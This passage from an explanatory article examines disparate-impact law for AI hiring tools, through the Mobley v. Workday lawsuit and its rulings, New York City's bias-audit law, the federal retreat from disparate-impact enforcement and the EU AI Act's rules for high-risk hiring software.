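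### Equally accurate models with different impacts

The third step matters more for software than it did for paper tests, because a developer can produce many models from the same data. Several combinations of features often predict the training label about equally well, and small choices about which features to include, or even the random numbers used in training, can determine which combination a model uses. Two models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes on different people.

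Suppose 700 people from group A and 300 from group B apply, and half of each group is qualified. A vendor trains two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 480 | 480 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 110 | 110 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 90 | 90 |
| Qualified applicants rejected in A | 50 (14%) | 70 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants rejected in B | 60 (40%) | 40 (27%) |
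| Impact ratio for B | 0.69 | 0.87 |

An employer would interview the same number of people with either model, and 81% of them would be qualified. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model, and might use the first without knowing that the second existed. The second is a less discriminatory alternative, though an additional 20 qualified people from A would not get an interview if the employer used it.

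A vendor can easily search for such alternatives by training many models and comparing them, much as pymetrics did when it tested models against the four-fifths rule before release. Applicants who sue would need the training data, or at least records of how the model scored people, to do the same.

Employers also worry that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups could itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had done well. But it said that employers may consider how to design a test, before giving it, so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing between models before any applicant has a score looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on that.

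### The case against Workday

The most important lawsuit on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring software and said he was rejected for all of them. Some rejections arrived within an hour of the application and outside business hours, according to the Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history from the University of Michigan.

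The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, and that the AI therefore reproduces old preferences. Workday disputes this. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), an article from Dayton's BIN 1340 that draws on Reuters reporting, adds that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college that the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

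Mobley's 100 rejections may be weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But the average includes jobs with many openings and few applicants. If only one application in 100 led to an offer, 37% of people who sent 100 would get none. The strength of the evidence depends on which jobs Mobley applied for and how well he fitted them.

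The speed of the rejections suggests that software sent them, but it doesn't show which software. An employer's own question about work permits can also trigger a rejection at two in the morning. In the 2025 order, Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, wrote that if an employer chose the criteria and Workday's system merely applied them, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet and would not be liable as the employer's agent. The lawsuit therefore doesn't cover filters that employers set up themselves, such as a rule against career gaps.

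### What the court has decided

Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She let the disparate-impact claims continue because Workday could be liable as an agent to which employers had delegated part of their hiring. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court had asked at an earlier hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected all graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors were exempt, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case, because an employer that didn't know about the rule couldn't have intended to discriminate.

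In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to opt in to a collective action if they had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected the applicant automatically. One tool labels applicants as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match, and Lin left open whether a label below "strong" counts as a denial.

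The standard of proof for this order was low, though some news reports treated it as a finding against Workday. Lin had to decide only whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations that they were in a similar position, and the direct result was that other applicants would be notified of the case. The often-repeated figure of 1.1 billion comes from Workday's argument that the group was too large. It counts all applications rejected using Workday's software, whether or not any AI had scored them.

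Workday also argued that its tools might affect older applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that a common policy can have a net disparate impact even if some parts of a company show none. A group lawsuit against a vendor depends on what its applicants have in common, so the plaintiffs have reason to use pooled figures, which may hide the worst cases. In the pymetrics records, large gaps at some positions nearly vanished when the researchers pooled all the jobs. Examining each job separately would reveal such gaps but would support Workday's argument that the claims don't belong together.

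In July 2025, the court extended the collective to tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024. In March 2026, Lin ruled that federal law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims about age, as HR Dive reported. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes her later decision to allow claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The decision also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

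The table shows where the main points stood in late November 2026.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Workday intended to discriminate | Dismissed |
| A software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent | Ruled possible, but not yet proved of Workday |
| Applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age | Ruled yes |
| Applicants aged 40 or over can sue together | Provisionally allowed, and Workday is contesting it |
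| Applicants can bring class claims about race, sex, age and disability | Requested in September 2026, not decided |
| Workday's AI has an adverse impact on any group | Alleged, not proved |

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not necessarily show that Workday's tools rejected qualified people. Lin held that plaintiffs do not have to show they were qualified to make an initial case for disparate impact. When applicants seek a court order to stop the practice, their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when individuals seek damages. The first stage therefore mostly concerns selection rates, and a finding of adverse impact at that stage would not show how often the tools rejected qualified applicants.

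### Workday's reply

Workday has said throughout that its customers make the decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI uses only the qualifications in an application, which it compares with those the employer wants, and that the tools "are not trained to use—or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. Even if this is true, the tools could still have an adverse impact, because a model can use proxies for race or age without identifying either.

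On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. They concern three features:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements for a vacancy.
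- Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might consider for a new job.

Workday says that two companies built these features with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The first two features assess people who have applied, while Fetch affects who hears about a job, so a single pass rate would not describe all three.

The earlier complaint also mentioned a connector that allegedly brought pymetrics assessments into Workday's system. Workday said the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The connector is not among the three features in the November filings, so the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics records are not evidence about the tools now at issue.

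Workday's main argument against the collective is that there is "no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The 15,000 figure should therefore not be read as the number of people AI rejected. Under a 2025 notice plan, applicants needed to know only that they were over 40 and had applied through Workday. An administrator would then check whether the employers used the AI features, and the employers would help determine whether the applicant had been denied a recommendation.

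Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The criticism is fair, because the declarations can't show that the features caused the rejections, but it is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Suppose employers interview 10% of younger applicants whether or not they use a feature, but interview 9% of older applicants without it and 6% with it. The impact ratio for older applicants would be 0.9 without the feature and 0.6 with it, yet the share of them reporting rejection or silence would differ only slightly, at 91% and 94%. Detecting such a difference requires pass rates by age, with the features on and off.

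Those figures do not seem to exist in the case. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not ruled on these claims. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Why the plaintiffs have so little data

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiffs asked Workday for the group-membership data it had used to test its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", according to a 2025 discovery order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted the answer.

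A year later, Beeler ruled on Workday's bias-testing data, which the company did have. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she let Workday keep the data confidential because its lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The two answers may be consistent. For example, Workday could have tested with estimates of people's race or sex instead of recorded information, or the second dispute could have covered other tests. Outsiders can't tell whether either is true or learn what the tests found.

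In the same decision, Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Beeler encouraged the parties to reach an agreement. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, so a rough analysis might be possible if the plaintiffs get the records.

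Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it gives the companies with the best evidence on their own tools a reason to keep it secret. The court ruled as it did partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. A law that requires companies to publish their results, like New York City's, would avoid this problem.

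### New York City's audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

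Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that dislikes its audit result could conclude that a recruiter's involvement puts the tool outside the law, and leave the audit unpublished. The published results may therefore be more favorable than average, so it would be a mistake to use them to estimate how often tools have an adverse impact.

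Enforcement has been weak. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they haven't been told that it scored them.

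Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the required calculation would still miss a lot, because an audit can combine all the jobs for which an employer uses a tool and, in some circumstances, data from several employers. Combining the data this way would have hidden the severe gaps at some positions in the pymetrics records.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison is a poor guide to outcomes at an employer that interviews only the top few percent, because the same gap in scores can produce a much lower impact ratio when fewer applicants pass.

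The law also doesn't require analysis by age or disability, so an audit that only meets its requirements would reveal nothing about the claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined. Because the law requires only selection rates, such an audit can't show whether the rejected applicants were qualified.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC can investigate employers and demand their records, so it could once have filled some of these gaps. When Workday tried to have Mobley's case dismissed, the EEOC supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC then moved to close its pending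 disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, challenged the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of disparate-impact law as unconstitutional. In the opinion, summarized in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the department argues that the current interpretation pressures employers to make decisions based on race. The department would instead presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and hold employers liable only for those with "no plausible job-relatedness".

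That would largely remove the second step of the test. An employer that rejects people with career gaps could plausibly argue that skills fade, and would not need data to show it. Employers could use the same defense for most of the proxy features described earlier.

A group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, replied on July 1. They point out that since 1964 the Civil Rights Act has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't depend on motive. They also object that the department relied on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They say the department offered no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. In their view, disparate-impact law is one of the few things that make employers check automated tools for unjustified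 barriers.

The former officials have a strong argument about the statute, because Congress put the three steps into it in 1991, but only the Supreme Court can settle whether the Constitution permits those steps. The department's opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. States can also enforce their own laws. Since October 1, 2026, for example, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, as Mills reports.

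The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The proposal is under review, so the change is not final. In a separate vote on June 30, 2026, the EEOC rescinded two other long-standing documents, but those were about voluntary affirmative action, and their removal left the four-fifths rule in place.

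Rescinding the guidelines would leave the disparate-impact test in place but could reduce the evidence available for it. The guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by sex, race and ethnicity. Without the guidelines, more employers might stop asking applicants for this information. Future plaintiffs and researchers could then find many rejected applicants but have no way to compare racial groups, the same problem Mobley's lawyers have with age groups.

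Another proposal would end the EEO-1 reports, in which larger private employers count their staff by job category, sex and race. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whether a gap arose in advertising, screening or interviews. They can still help identify employers whose workforce looks unusual for their industry, and they can be used as evidence. Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its own reports because the company uses the same AI tools as its customers, and the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

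### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which puts duties on vendors and employers before anyone sues. Vendors will have to assess risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to that oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell candidates that they are using it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

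The act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and doesn't require employers to publish pass rates by group. It does allow vendors, under strict conditions, to use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Regulators will also be able to demand a vendor's documentation without first finding a rejected applicant.
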